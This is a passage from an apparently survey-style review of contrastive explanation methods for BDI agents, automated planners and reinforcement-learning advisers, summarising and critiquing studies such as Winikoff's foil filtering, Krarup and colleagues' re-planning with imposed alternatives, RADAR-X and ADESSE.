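Fetching the agent's own card and borrowing a colleague's are both ways of getting a staff card for kitchen coffee, so the paths split at "get a staff card". The answer therefore leaves out everything about choosing the kitchen and includes only that the agent had its own card and preferred it to a colleague's.

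Winikoff gives only this foil, but his definition is precise enough to try others. If the foil is "go to the shop", the paths split at the top of the tree and the filter keeps all six reasons. At least two are irrelevant. Ann's absence is equally a reason to go to the shop or the kitchen, so Lipton's difference condition would exclude it, and the preference between two staff cards has nothing to do with the shop. The filter selects reasons by their position in the tree and usually doesn't check whether they count against the foil. The exception is a choice with a fixed order, where it drops the failed conditions of any branches listed before the foil's.

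### When nobody names the foil

If the person just asks "why X?", the method finds every valid foil, works out the contrastive answer for each, and combines them:

E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/F), over all valid foils F of X

It therefore drops a reason only if it would do so for every foil. To be a valid foil, F must branch off from X at a point where the agent had to choose, and F and X must each be a possible first action on their own branches. This test is a shortcut, because checking whether the agent could really have done F instead would mean exploring other possible runs of the program.

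In the coffee example, the valid foils for the agent fetching its own card are borrowing a colleague's, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Explaining why the agent didn't go to the shop already takes all six reasons, so the combined answer is no shorter than the full one. The method shortens the answer more when the choice comes later in a plan. If the kitchen plan began with fetching a cup, so that getting a card came later, borrowing a colleague's card would be the only valid foil and the answer would shrink to two reasons.

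Some actions have no valid foil. Once the agent has its card, going to the kitchen is the next step in the plan, so the formula gives an empty answer to "why did you go to the kitchen?" This makes some sense if the person should have asked about the earlier choice, but it won't help someone who didn't know the agent had made one.

### Length and speed

To measure how much shorter the contrastive answers were, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, up to five levels, and two to five branches at each node above the actions. He based these settings on a 22-node tree from earlier research. For every action and every valid foil, his program counted the reasons in the full answer and in the contrastive one.

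Once full answers had more than 10 reasons, the median contrastive answer stayed at about the same length while full answers grew to around 25 reasons. This is expected because a deeper tree adds reasons above the split, and the filter removes most of them. Two trees from a programming competition, for controlling a lift and for planning deliveries, also gave much shorter contrastive answers. But the medians can hide foils like the coffee shop, for which the contrastive answer is no shorter than the full one. The test also covered only one foil at a time, so it didn't measure how long answers are when nobody names the foil.

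Winikoff did not report how long the explanations take to generate. According to Winikoff and colleagues, the earlier algorithm for full answers takes a number of steps proportional to N. The contrastive version adds only simple checks on which nodes two actions share, but if the foil is unstated, it must repeat the work for each valid foil. Judging from the algorithm, the delay is probably too short to notice with trees this small.

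### The human study

Winikoff then ran an online survey that received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one of two attention checks and another 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. One group saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations and one saw none, with about 35 people in each.

Each participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Software generated the explanations, and Winikoff translated them into English manually. In one scenario, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and has no mixer. The contrastive explanation includes only the missing mixer.

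The table shows median trust on a five-point scale.

| | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

(The paper reverses the two medians for full explanations in one passage, but they are the lowest in their rows either way.)

Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, clearly for the robot (p = 0.009) but only just for the drone (p = 0.042). Trust with either kind of explanation did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation. The groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

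Full explanations also did some harm. In two of the six scenarios, people who read them were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suggests that the explanations may have been too long or too complex. They contained only three to seven reasons, though, so the study didn't test the long answers for which a contrastive explanation saves most. (Other evidence that explanations can do harm comes later.)

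The remaining results are weaker. In two scenarios, people who read contrastive explanations were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read full ones, and in one scenario they felt they understood it better. With six separate tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one positive result about a quarter of the time. The two groups didn't differ in how they rated the quality of the explanations or the amount of detail.

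The trust results call for caution for two other reasons. Winikoff excluded the 27 people because their answers about trust disagreed with each other, so he used the outcome he was measuring to decide whom to count. Also, in two of the drone scenarios, the full explanation as printed in his supplementary material gives the drone's task as guiding the first responder, when its task was to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions leave this out. The apparent mistake may have lowered trust in the full explanations for a reason unrelated to their length.

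The system also acted sensibly in every scenario, so higher trust was appropriate. But the study can't show whether contrastive explanations help people notice when an agent is wrong.

### A foil nobody had in mind

At the end of the survey, all participants saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one of the remaining two scenarios they had no significant preference, and in the other they were split between the two explanations.

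Winikoff suggests that people may have preferred the full explanation in some scenarios because they had a different foil in mind from the one the software used. In one of these scenarios, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The software's foil was flipping it by throwing it, so the contrastive explanation says only that the robot has a spatula. It leaves out that the first side was cooked, which is true whichever way the robot flips the pancake. Someone wondering why the robot flipped it now rather than later would need that fact. The explanation also doesn't mention throwing, so it doesn't tell people which foil the software used.

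The other scenario also fits the suggestion. A drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station, and the contrastive explanation is that it did this instead of charging because it was not at the station. Hardly anyone would have expected it to charge before it got there. This explanation did name its foil, so naming a foil isn't enough if it is the wrong one.

The suggestion is plausible, but Winikoff made it after seeing the results, and the survey didn't ask people what they had expected. He advises letting users name the foil themselves. The alternative is to predict the foil, as in a later case about exercise advice.

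A smaller study supports leaving details out of an explanation, provided the key facts remain. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as going to the dishwasher before collecting the cups. On a five-point scale of usefulness, explanations that gave the key facts behind the action averaged 4.38. Long lists of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88, long lists of its intentions 3.34, and its overall goal alone 1.59. The goal probably scored low because people already knew the robot's task, and the goal applied equally to the action they had expected.

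Wang and colleagues also found that each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that someone wanted an explanation. Their software keeps a list of the actions a user would expect after each action, and explains an action only if it isn't on the list. A list like this could also supply likely foils.

### Whether the reasons are the real ones

In a BDI agent, the conditions that the explanation cites can be the same ones the agent checked when it chose a plan. If the explanation is that Ann was out, the agent looked for the belief "Ann is in her office", didn't find it and ruled out the branch that required it. The explanation is faithful by construction because it doesn't rely on a surrogate model, which might fit badly. The agent's belief may still be wrong. Ann may have come back, and a faithful explanation would let her colleague spot the mistake.

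This depends on the tree accurately representing the program that ran. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues) argues that explanations should come from a record of what the agent did, not from its abstract plans. One problem with using the abstract plans is that real plans can call themselves and run many times. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot checks one place after another for rubbish. The explanation of why it picked some up includes both "no garbage" and "garbage" at the same location, which makes sense only because each belief has a time attached.

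Valuings are a more serious problem, because the 2026 method infers them from the choice. If two branches were available and the agent took one, the explanation will be that the agent preferred that one. But Jason, a widely used language for BDI agents, checks plans in the order they appear and takes the first that applies. "I preferred my own card" might then mean only that the programmer listed that plan first. Winikoff's tree can represent this correctly as a choice with a fixed order, which produces no valuings, but someone has to label it that way. AgentSpeaX reports a preference in Jason only when there is separate information about preferences.

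One could test a reason by changing it and running the agent again. For example, if the agent no longer had its own card, it should borrow a colleague's. Winikoff reports no test of this kind and no measure of fidelity, so the argument that the explanations are accurate depends on how the method works.

That case is weaker if the agent has no such tree. Winikoff suggests modelling an agent's observed behaviour as a graph and ascribing beliefs and intentions to it. This would produce a surrogate model, whose fidelity would need measuring. AgentSpeaX raises a related concern that when BDI agents use language models to generate plans, those plans may lack the stable structure an explainer needs.

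### Ex-Plan

*Ex-Plan*, a 2026 method by Davies and Esfandiari, uses the agent's own plans and log instead of a separate tree. In one example, a robot's owner asks it for a beer. The robot orders some online, and the owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge.

1. Find the plan that produced the action. Here it is the plan for ordering beer when the fridge is empty.
2. Find the plans that contain the foil, and pick the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the first plan. This is the plan for getting beer from the fridge.
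3. List the conditions that only the foil's plan requires. The only one is that there is beer in the fridge.
4. Search the log backwards for the event that made this condition false. The answer is the moment when the robot reached the fridge and deleted its belief that there was beer inside.

Winikoff's method would also find that there was no beer in the fridge, but Ex-Plan adds when and how the belief changed. The event Ex-Plan finds isn't always the original cause. In another example, a car turns left instead of right because of heavy traffic. Ex-Plan finds the removal of "right" from the planned route, but the traffic report that caused this is further back in the log.

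Ex-Plan works only if the person names a foil and something ruled that foil out. It could not answer the question about the two staff cards, because both were available and the log contains no event that made borrowing either one impossible. Davies and Esfandiari tried the method on three small programs, without human participants. They don't report how long explanations took to generate, only that the work depends mainly on the length of the log.

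## Planners that solve the problem again with the alternative imposed

A planner receives a description of a task (the starting situation, the goal, what each action requires and changes, and how to measure cost) and searches for a low-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Why the plan includes action A rather than the foil, action B, depends on how all the actions fit together, so an explainer can't look up a written condition that ruled out B, as it could for an agent with ready-made plans. Instead, it can force B into the plan, run the planner again and see how the cost changes.

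Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) developed this method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* after studying what people ask about plans. Fifteen people watched videos of three plans and asked 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions. The researchers classed 151 of the 168 (90%) as contrastive questions about a particular choice in the plan. In 75 of these, the foil was only the absence of the action, as in "why does the robot go there, rather than not go there?" Such a foil usually helps little, but it is more useful with a planner, because a plan without the action must reach the goal another way, and the planner can find that way and its cost.

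### From a question to a second plan

The method has six steps:

1. The user picks a type of question from a menu and fills in the actions, as in "Why is action B not in the plan?"
2. Software turns the question into a constraint. To force B in, it invents a fact, "B has happened", which only B can make true, and adds this fact to the goal. To keep A out, it starts with the fact "A has not happened", which A would make false, and requires the fact to be true at the end.
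3. The same planner solves the constrained task.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original task description.
5. The user sees the two plans side by side with their costs. Colours mark the actions that stayed, moved, disappeared or were added.
6. The user accepts one of the plans or asks another question, which can add a further constraint.

An earlier paper on the approach, *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), defines the comparison as the actions kept, removed and added, and the difference in cost.

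### A delivery example

Krarup and colleagues use a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Tom starts at shelf 5 and Jerry at shelf 3. The first pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and the second from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can put a pallet on it, and a robot can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. Only one robot fits at each shelf. A plan is better the fewer minutes it takes.

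The planner's best plan takes 20.0 minutes. Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1, then moves out of the way to shelf 2. Jerry takes the first pallet to shelf 6, picks up the second one there and takes it to shelf 1.

Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it. When the planner is forced to include that action, the new plan takes 23.5 minutes, 3.5 minutes longer than the original. Tom sets up both shelves, comes back for the second pallet and delivers it, while Jerry waits at shelf 5 for shelf 6 to become free. The new plan keeps nine of the original actions, removes four and adds four.

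Other questions about the same plan give these results:

| Question | New plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Why does Tom go on to shelf 2? | 23.5 min | Tom would block shelf 1, so Tom has to deliver the second pallet |
| Why does Jerry unload the first pallet before the second? | 27.5 min | Tom delivers the first pallet instead |
| Why doesn't Tom set up shelf 4? | 23.0 min | Tom sets it up and nobody uses it |
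| Why does Tom set up shelf 6 at that point, rather than load the second pallet? | None | Both robots are carrying pallets and no shelf is ready |

The first answer is good because moving to shelf 2 looks pointless until the user sees the plan without it. The next two show that a planner can satisfy a constraint without addressing what the user wanted to know. The user who asked about Jerry's order presumably wanted to see Jerry make both deliveries in the opposite order, which would require another constraint. The user who asked about shelf 4 presumably had some purpose in mind for it, but the extra 3 minutes come from an errand that serves none.

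Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter constraint that required setting up shelf 4 to contribute to the goal. In the new plan, which took 29.0 minutes, Tom puts the first pallet down on shelf 4, picks it up again and continues to shelf 6.

### What users made of it

In a second study, 20 volunteers imagined that they worked in the warehouse and questioned this plan until they were satisfied. Ten used the full system. The other ten saw each new plan next to the original, but without the colours or the highlighted costs. Median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 out of 5 for the first group and 3 for the second. People with the full system asked 5.1 questions on average and spent 24 minutes, compared with 3.7 questions and 21 minutes for the others.

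The reported p-value for the difference in satisfaction, about one in ten million, is too small for a test on 20 people. With the reported t of 5.57, it should be about three in 100,000. The test probably treated each person's several ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty. Both groups got the second plan, so the study shows the value of highlighting the differences, not of solving the problem again. It also measured satisfaction, not whether people could answer questions about the plan correctly.

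Some participants wanted more than a list of differences. One asked for "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". That seems fair, because a list of eight changed actions and a loss of 3.5 minutes leaves out the main reason for the loss, which is that only one robot fits at a shelf.

In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) look for reasons of this kind by removing details from the task until the gap between the two plans is as small as possible. In the warehouse, for example, letting two robots stand at one shelf would shrink the gap from 3.5 minutes to at most 0.5. People seem to reason in a similar way. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) found that participants explaining why one plan was better than another also left out details of the task.

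### How long a second plan takes

To measure speed, Krarup and colleagues took 12 planning-competition problems about space station crews, lifts and depots full of crates. They generated 70 random questions about each, 840 in all, and gave the planner three minutes per question (six for one hard problem).

For each of the 12 problems, the median answer took less than 4 seconds longer to compute than the original plan. A planner that needed a minute for the original plan would therefore typically need about a minute for each answer. The extremes both came from one depot problem, which had originally taken 245 seconds. One answer took 117 seconds longer than that, and another took almost no time. The quick answer was to a question about replacing one action with another at a given point. For questions of this type, the software keeps the plan up to that point and solves only the rest.

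The times make the planner look somewhat faster than it is. They measure how long it took to find its first plan, although it could often find a better one by searching for longer. They also exclude the 86 questions (10%) for which it found no plan in time. Questions that removed an action were the hardest, with 30 failures out of 120.

In a separate test on 30 problems, Krarup and colleagues asked up to 12 questions in sequence, and each new plan had to satisfy all the earlier constraints as well. After all 12 questions, the planner could still solve 20 of the problems within five minutes. When it failed, the cause was usually one especially difficult constraint rather than a gradual slowdown. A user can therefore ask such a system many questions in a row, but any one of them may go unanswered.

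### Correcting the user's picture of the task

Sometimes a user suggests an impossible plan because they have misunderstood the task. There is then no second plan to show them, so they need a correction instead. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that finds the smallest correction that defeats the user's suggestion, called the foil. Under the paper's general definition, a foil is defeated if it costs at least as much as the recommended plan in the user's corrected understanding of the task. The explanations that RADAR-X computes must go further and show that the foil is impossible. If the foil is possible but has a higher cost, the system reports the difference.

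RADAR-X needs two task descriptions, its own and one of what the user believes. In the example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, wants a plan that includes four actions: deploying small engines, deploying big engines, posting on social media and speaking to the media. According to the system's description, the chief can't deploy both kinds of engine. Nor can the chief speak to the media after the post, because the media will already have picked up the news. The chief knows neither of these facts. The system answers as follows:

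1. Restrict the chief's description so that only plans with all four actions, in the order given, count as solutions.
2. Add facts from the system's own description, looking for the smallest set that will do.
3. After each addition, test whether any solution is left.
4. Stop when there is none, and show the chief the facts added.

RADAR-X explains that posting on social media prevents speaking to the media. That fact alone rules out the foil, so the explanation leaves out the second problem, which involves the engines. A chief who drops the social media post and asks again will then encounter that problem. To avoid this extra step, RADAR-X can also list the groups of conflicting actions, here two pairs, and ask the chief which action in each pair matters more.

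The explanation took 51 seconds to generate because the search can call a planner for every set of facts it tries. A quicker test can replace the planner, and the corrections found this way still defeat the foil, but they may not be the smallest.

Valmeekam and colleagues also asked 35 students to choose a plan for a delivery task and then look at the system's suggestion. Because the researchers had withheld two facts, the suggestion seemed invalid. Of the 32 students who asked for an explanation, 12 chose "why not my plan?" and 20 chose the broader "why this plan rather than all others?", even though they had each just picked a plan that could serve as the foil. This is some evidence that people don't always have one particular alternative in mind, although the students had no real stake in the task.

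The first kind of answer gave students one missing fact, then the second if they asked for more, while the other kind gave both at once. Among students who got the facts one at a time, 83% accepted the plan, compared with 42% of those who got both together. The groups were small and students chose their own, so those who asked about their own plan may have been easier to persuade from the start.

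### When one solution has to suit several people

A person may also question a recommendation that is good for a group but bad for them. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, a 2024 conference paper by Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, extends the method of Krarup and colleagues to such cases. In their example, several people share a storage depot that can't hold everything, and Alice asks why it doesn't hold her bed. The system solves the problem again with the constraint that her bed must be included. In the new solution, Alice's bed replaces Bob's. Alice values hers at 2 and Bob values his at 4, so the group loses 2 points.

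The system can give this answer as the total loss alone, or as a list of every change and what it is worth to the person affected, much like an additive model's list of contributions.

A new solution can differ from the old one in ways that have nothing to do with the question. Zehtabi and colleagues limit this with a penalty for changes. The solver now maximises

α × (quality of the solution) − β × (number of changes)

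If α is much larger than β, the solver finds the best solution that includes Alice's bed, and breaks ties in favour of fewer changes. If β is much larger, it finds the one with the fewest changes, which makes the explanation shorter. But a better solution with more changes may exist, and then the explanation shows Alice a larger loss than necessary.

Zehtabi and colleagues tested both settings with 100 questions on each of four kinds of problem: shared storage, dividing up tasks, seating wedding guests and planning delivery routes. On the smallest problems, the two settings gave the same length and quality for 67 of the storage questions, 39 of the seating questions, 30 of the task questions and 9 of the route questions. The explanations weren't always short, ranging in their plots from about 2 to 12 changes for storage and from 10 to 30 for seating only eight guests.

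Producing an explanation took less time than finding the original solution for seating and route problems, but more for storage and task problems. The two times usually differed by no more than a factor of ten, and the difference didn't grow with the size of the problem. The largest seating and route problems had only 12 guests or stops, though, while the largest storage and task problems had 1,000 people or tasks.

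In the first of two user studies, 207 computer science students saw solutions that were deliberately bad for them. Each then received either an apology ("Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated"), the total loss or the full list of changes. The table shows their mean satisfaction with the explanation on a five-point scale.

| | Apology | Total loss | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1.64 | 2.95 | 3.17 |
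| Tasks | 1.97 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Seating | 1.65 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| Routes | 2.16 | 2.87 | 3.63 |

The full list did significantly better than the total loss on only two problems, seating and routes, which Zehtabi and colleagues consider the more complicated ones. Explanations also made people somewhat happier with the solution itself. For storage, average satisfaction was 1.52 before any explanation, 1.58 after the apology and 2.77 after the full list. The wish to complain fell from 4.32 to 4.11 after the apology and to 2.97 after the full list.

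A second study, with 40 people, compared the full list with counterfactual explanations, which described what a person could have told the system to get the result they wanted. For storage, people who read the full list were significantly less inclined to complain (3.05 against 3.81). For seating, there was no significant difference, and average satisfaction with the solution was slightly lower after either explanation than before.

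These ratings measure how well people accept a bad result, not whether they understood it or would still have complained about an unfair one. The full list also shows Alice how much Bob values his bed, which he may prefer to keep private. Zehtabi and colleagues leave privacy to future work.

### Comparing manoeuvres the planner has already scored

Some planners score many alternatives on the way to a recommendation, so an explainer can look up a foil without solving the problem again. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a planner that helps ships avoid collisions. The planner generates possible manoeuvres, each a fixed change to the ship's speed and course. It predicts where each would take the ship and gives it a penalty score with seven parts, which cover collision risk, the international collision regulations, departures from the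 planned speed and course, and abrupt changes. It then proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest score, and an officer either approves it or takes control.

The explanation comes from four steps:

1. Choose a characteristic for the alternative, such as a turn to port or a lower speed. Jose and colleagues chose these by hand for each scenario.
2. Find the cheapest manoeuvre with that characteristic.
3. Find the part of the cost on which the proposed manoeuvre beats the alternative by the most.
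4. Express that part in terms an officer uses, such as the distance at the closest point of approach, and put it into a ready-made sentence.

The system makes the same comparison with the ship's original route. Its explanations never include the proposed manoeuvre's disadvantages, and the one advantage they give may not outweigh them. Klein's program, by contrast, kept adding advantages until they outweighed the disadvantages.

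Four experienced deck officers watched videos of four simulated encounters and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre in each. All four officers accepted it in both encounters with a single ship. When two ships were approaching head-on, three officers declined. They wanted to contact the other ships and then make a manoeuvre that breaks one of the collision regulations. The planner could score such a manoeuvre and penalise the breach, but its cost function did not account for an agreement between the crews that would make the manoeuvre safe. In the last encounter, which also involved several ships, one officer declined.

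The officers said comparing manoeuvres helped them understand the system's reasoning, and one said the alternative had helped in deciding to accept the proposal in the head-on encounter. They were less sure that the explanations contained enough information for a decision, possibly because the display lacked tools they normally use, such as radar plots and an electronic chart.

The officers' ratings of how explanations affected their ability to react quickly suggested more workload, which Jose and colleagues attribute to the extra information to take in. The extra reading helps little in a simple encounter. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the trajectory on the map already made the reason clear. Another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships are involved. Jose and colleagues conclude that it may be best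 to show explanations only on request.

Choosing the foil was a problem here too. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One pointed out that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so a slower alternative is not worth showing.

The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence of an effect. It didn't measure workload or reaction times directly, and the officers could pause and rewind the videos. Jose and colleagues also warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

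### Whether the foil is really worse

With a perfect solver, a foil can never beat the recommendation, because every plan that satisfies the added constraint also solves the original task. Real solvers often stop at a plan that is merely good. Let c(P) be the lowest possible cost for the original task and c(Q) the lowest possible cost with the foil imposed. If the solver's two plans cost e_P and e_Q more than these minimums, then

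reported gap = c(Q) − c(P) + e_Q − e_P

The foil therefore looks worse than it is if the planner searches poorly for the second plan, and better than it is if the planner searches poorly for the first. Krarup and colleagues found clear cases where the first search was poor. For one depot problem, the original plan had a duration of 256, and a randomly generated question led to a plan that was 85 shorter, so the original was at least about 50% longer than necessary. One benefit of the method is that a user who doubts a plan may end up with a better one.

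The first error is harder to spot. Imposing the alternative from one question about a space station crew added 2,541 to a schedule of 2,880. The comparison doesn't show how much of this increase may come from the alternative itself and how much from the solver missing a better plan. Running the solver for longer would help, since any better plan it found with the alternative imposed would shrink the gap.

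The problem is worse when the solver finds no plan. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, studies tasks that mix discrete choices with continuously changing quantities such as speed. No algorithm can determine for every such task whether a plan exists, so a failed search may mean that the foil is impossible or only that the planner missed a solution. Sarwar uses a separate analysis to prove that no plan exists within set bounds. When a plan does exist, his software repeatedly tightens the constraints to look for a better one, which makes the comparison fairer to the foil.

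Even a perfect solver can only compare plans as the task description presents them. If the trip from shelf 6 to shelf 1 takes 8 minutes, not the 4 in the description, the warehouse comparison is wrong, and step 4 won't catch the mistake because it checks the new plan against the same description. Krarup and colleagues allow for this, since their user can decide that the description is wrong and reject every plan. RADAR-X is more vulnerable to such errors because it treats its own description as correct and changes the user's. If its description is wrong and the fire chief is right, the chief ends up with a false belief.

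Solving the problem again also justifies a recommendation without showing how the planner arrived at it. Sending Tom for the second pallet would add 3.5 minutes, but the planner may never have considered that option, so the delay may not be why it recommended something else. The ship planner is an exception because it scored the alternative and rejected it. None of these studies tested whether people could use the explanations to predict what the planner would recommend next.

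### What the explainer needs

Solving the problem again requires the task description and a solver, but not knowledge of how the solver works. Krarup and colleagues' software is a wrapper that can use any planner that reads the same standard language for describing tasks. RADAR-X also needs a description of what the user believes, which is hard to obtain in practice, although Valmeekam and colleagues note that the system can assume the user knows nothing if no description is available. The ship method depends more on the planner's internals because it needs the separate parts of the cost for every manoeuvre the planner considered, but it doesn't have to solve the problem again for each question, as the other methods do.

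All of these methods need a task description that a solver can use. An adviser that learned from trial and error may not have one, in which case the explainer has to estimate what the foil would have led to.

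## Advisers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, usually in a simulator, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward in the long run. This produces a policy, which assigns an action to every state (what the program can observe at a given moment). If a person makes the final decision, the policy's action becomes a recommendation.

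Many of these advisers compute a score for every option, including the ones they don't recommend. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and groups methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of actions, or a single action. Contrastive questions, such as "Why this rather than that?", are usually about a single action.

### What a Q-value leaves out

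The score is called a Q-value. It estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after, and so on. The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, so later rewards count for a little less. In Q-learning, a common training method, each step the program takes corrects the estimate:

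Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The max is the highest Q-value in the next state, s′, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current estimate is 40, the step brings a reward of −1, and the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 45. With γ = 0.99, the reward and the discounted future value add up to −1 + 0.99 × 45 = 43.55, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises a tenth of the way there, to about 40.4.

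Suppose that an adviser for taxi drivers earns 10 points for each passenger dropped off and loses 1 for every ten minutes without a passenger. It recommends driving north, which has a Q-value of 46, but the driver would rather stay where she is, which has a Q-value of 43. "North has the higher Q-value" is a completely faithful explanation, because the adviser always recommends the option with the highest Q-value, but it only restates the adviser's preference. If we ignore the discount, the gap of 3 could come from half an hour less empty driving, a 30% chance of one more fare, or a mixture of gains and losses. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, gives the example of a racing car that swerves. The car's Q-values don't show whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

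The gap between the two Q-values is also calculated as if the driver will follow the adviser's policy for the rest of her shift, which few drivers would guess. If she plans to ignore the adviser after the next fare, staying put may be better for her.

### ADESSE

Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *ADESSE*, explain AI advisers' recommendations to taxi drivers and to people operating aircraft that fight wildfires. Each adviser works in two stages. A neural network first makes a forecast, such as the number of passengers who will want a taxi in each cell of a city grid. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then uses the forecast to recommend a move. The researchers trained the taxi adviser's forecasting network on records of 186 million trips in New York.

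An ADESSE explanation has three parts:

1. A list of the inputs that contributed most to the forecast, such as recent requests, the hour or the weather. The driver can see this list for her current cell, the recommended one and the next few on the route. ADESSE ranks the inputs by their Shapley values.
2. A heatmap that combines the policy's inputs into one index for each cell. For taxis, the index is 0.75 times the ratio of expected requests to available taxis, plus 0.25 times the ratio of expected requests to the average for the grid.
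3. An arrow in each cell for the move the policy would recommend if the taxi were there now. Darker arrows mark cells where the choice matters more.

The arrows come directly from the policy, so they accurately show what it would recommend. The heatmap is less reliable as an explanation because the researchers designed the index themselves and the policy doesn't use it. The formula also sets the index to 0, the lowest value, for any cell with no available taxis, so a cell with many waiting passengers and no competing taxis gets the same colour as one with no passengers.

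ADESSE shows the whole policy and does not answer a contrastive question. A driver who wonders why she should go north rather than stay has to work it out from the colours and arrows. The shading of the arrows does involve a comparison, though, because the importance of a cell is

I = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

Importance is the gap in Q-value between the recommended move and the worst one, which is rarely the foil a driver has in mind. If driving south had a Q-value of 20 in the earlier example, the importance would be 26, although north is only 3 points better than staying. A dark arrow can therefore mark a cell where the two best moves are almost equally good. ADESSE also rescales importance so that the highest value on the map is 1 and the lowest is 0, which means the map has a darkest arrow even when no choice on it matters much.

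Replacing the lowest Q-value with the foil's would measure how large a mistake the driver would make by staying, but it still wouldn't explain why staying would be a mistake.

### Speed and the taxi game

Schleibaum and colleagues compared ADESSE with LIME, which they used to estimate how much each input affected the adviser's final recommendation. The times below are in seconds per explanation, averaged over 10 runs on a laptop.

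| Grid | Taxi, ADESSE | Taxi, LIME | Wildfire, ADESSE | Wildfire, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 20×20 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 40×40 | 5.9 | 18.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 80×80 | 25.5 | 41.2 | 3.0 | 8.5 |

ADESSE was faster every time, but for taxis it was eight times as fast on the smallest grid and only 1.6 times as fast on the largest. Applying SHAP to the whole adviser took more than two minutes for most of the models. ADESSE can still use SHAP for its first part because there SHAP only needs to explain the forecast, which has 20 inputs, for a few cells.

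To achieve this speed, ADESSE needs the forecast and the policy as separate parts, the Q-values for every cell, and an index designed for the task, whereas LIME needs only query access.

In the user study, 28 people played a taxi game for twelve moves with ADESSE explanations and twelve with LIME explanations. Half started with ADESSE. Participants chose faster with ADESSE, averaging 38.8 seconds per move compared with 52.8 with LIME (presumably seconds; the paper doesn't give the unit). They also rated ADESSE significantly higher on all seven satisfaction questions, including whether the explanations helped them understand the advice and decide what to do.

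Their average reward was 98.2 with ADESSE and 90.2 with LIME, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The abstract still lists a higher reward as a result, right after calling the gain in satisfaction significant.

The LIME explanations were also easy to beat, because each one consisted of five separate maps. Nobody played without explanations, so the study can't show whether ADESSE is better than the recommendation alone. People might have chosen even faster without an explanation to read. The researchers recorded how often people followed the advice but didn't report it. They also didn't test fidelity, for example by checking whether participants could predict the adviser's next recommendation.

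### Showing only where two policies differ

A driver who already has her own habits might need an explanation of only the situations in which the adviser would act differently, not of the whole policy. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this idea with policies for moving through a maze. Participants first memorised the simple policy of a character called Alice, who moves up in one half of the maze and down in the other. They then used decision trees to predict another player's moves. Complete trees gave a move for every position. Contrastive trees gave a move only where it differed from Alice's, and otherwise read "same as Alice".

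The contrastive trees never did significantly better than the complete ones. When both trees were large, or the contrastive one was larger, people answered faster with the complete tree. When both were small, people found the complete tree easier. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, with 4 or 5 endpoints instead of 9 or 10, there was no significant difference. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any of the four conditions.

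Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have taken extra effort, which cancelled out the benefit of a shorter explanation. A driver knows her own habits much better than participants knew Alice's, so she might need less effort. The researchers also excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions. The study's main limitation here is that the trees described what the player did without giving reasons, and there were none to give because the policies had been generated at random. The result is a reason for caution about shortening descriptions of behaviour, but is less relevant to answers to "why north rather than stay?"

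### Comparing what each choice leads to

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), by van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, proposes a method for explaining a recommendation by describing how its consequences differ from those of the foil. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid containing a forest, some traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up.

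The method works as follows:

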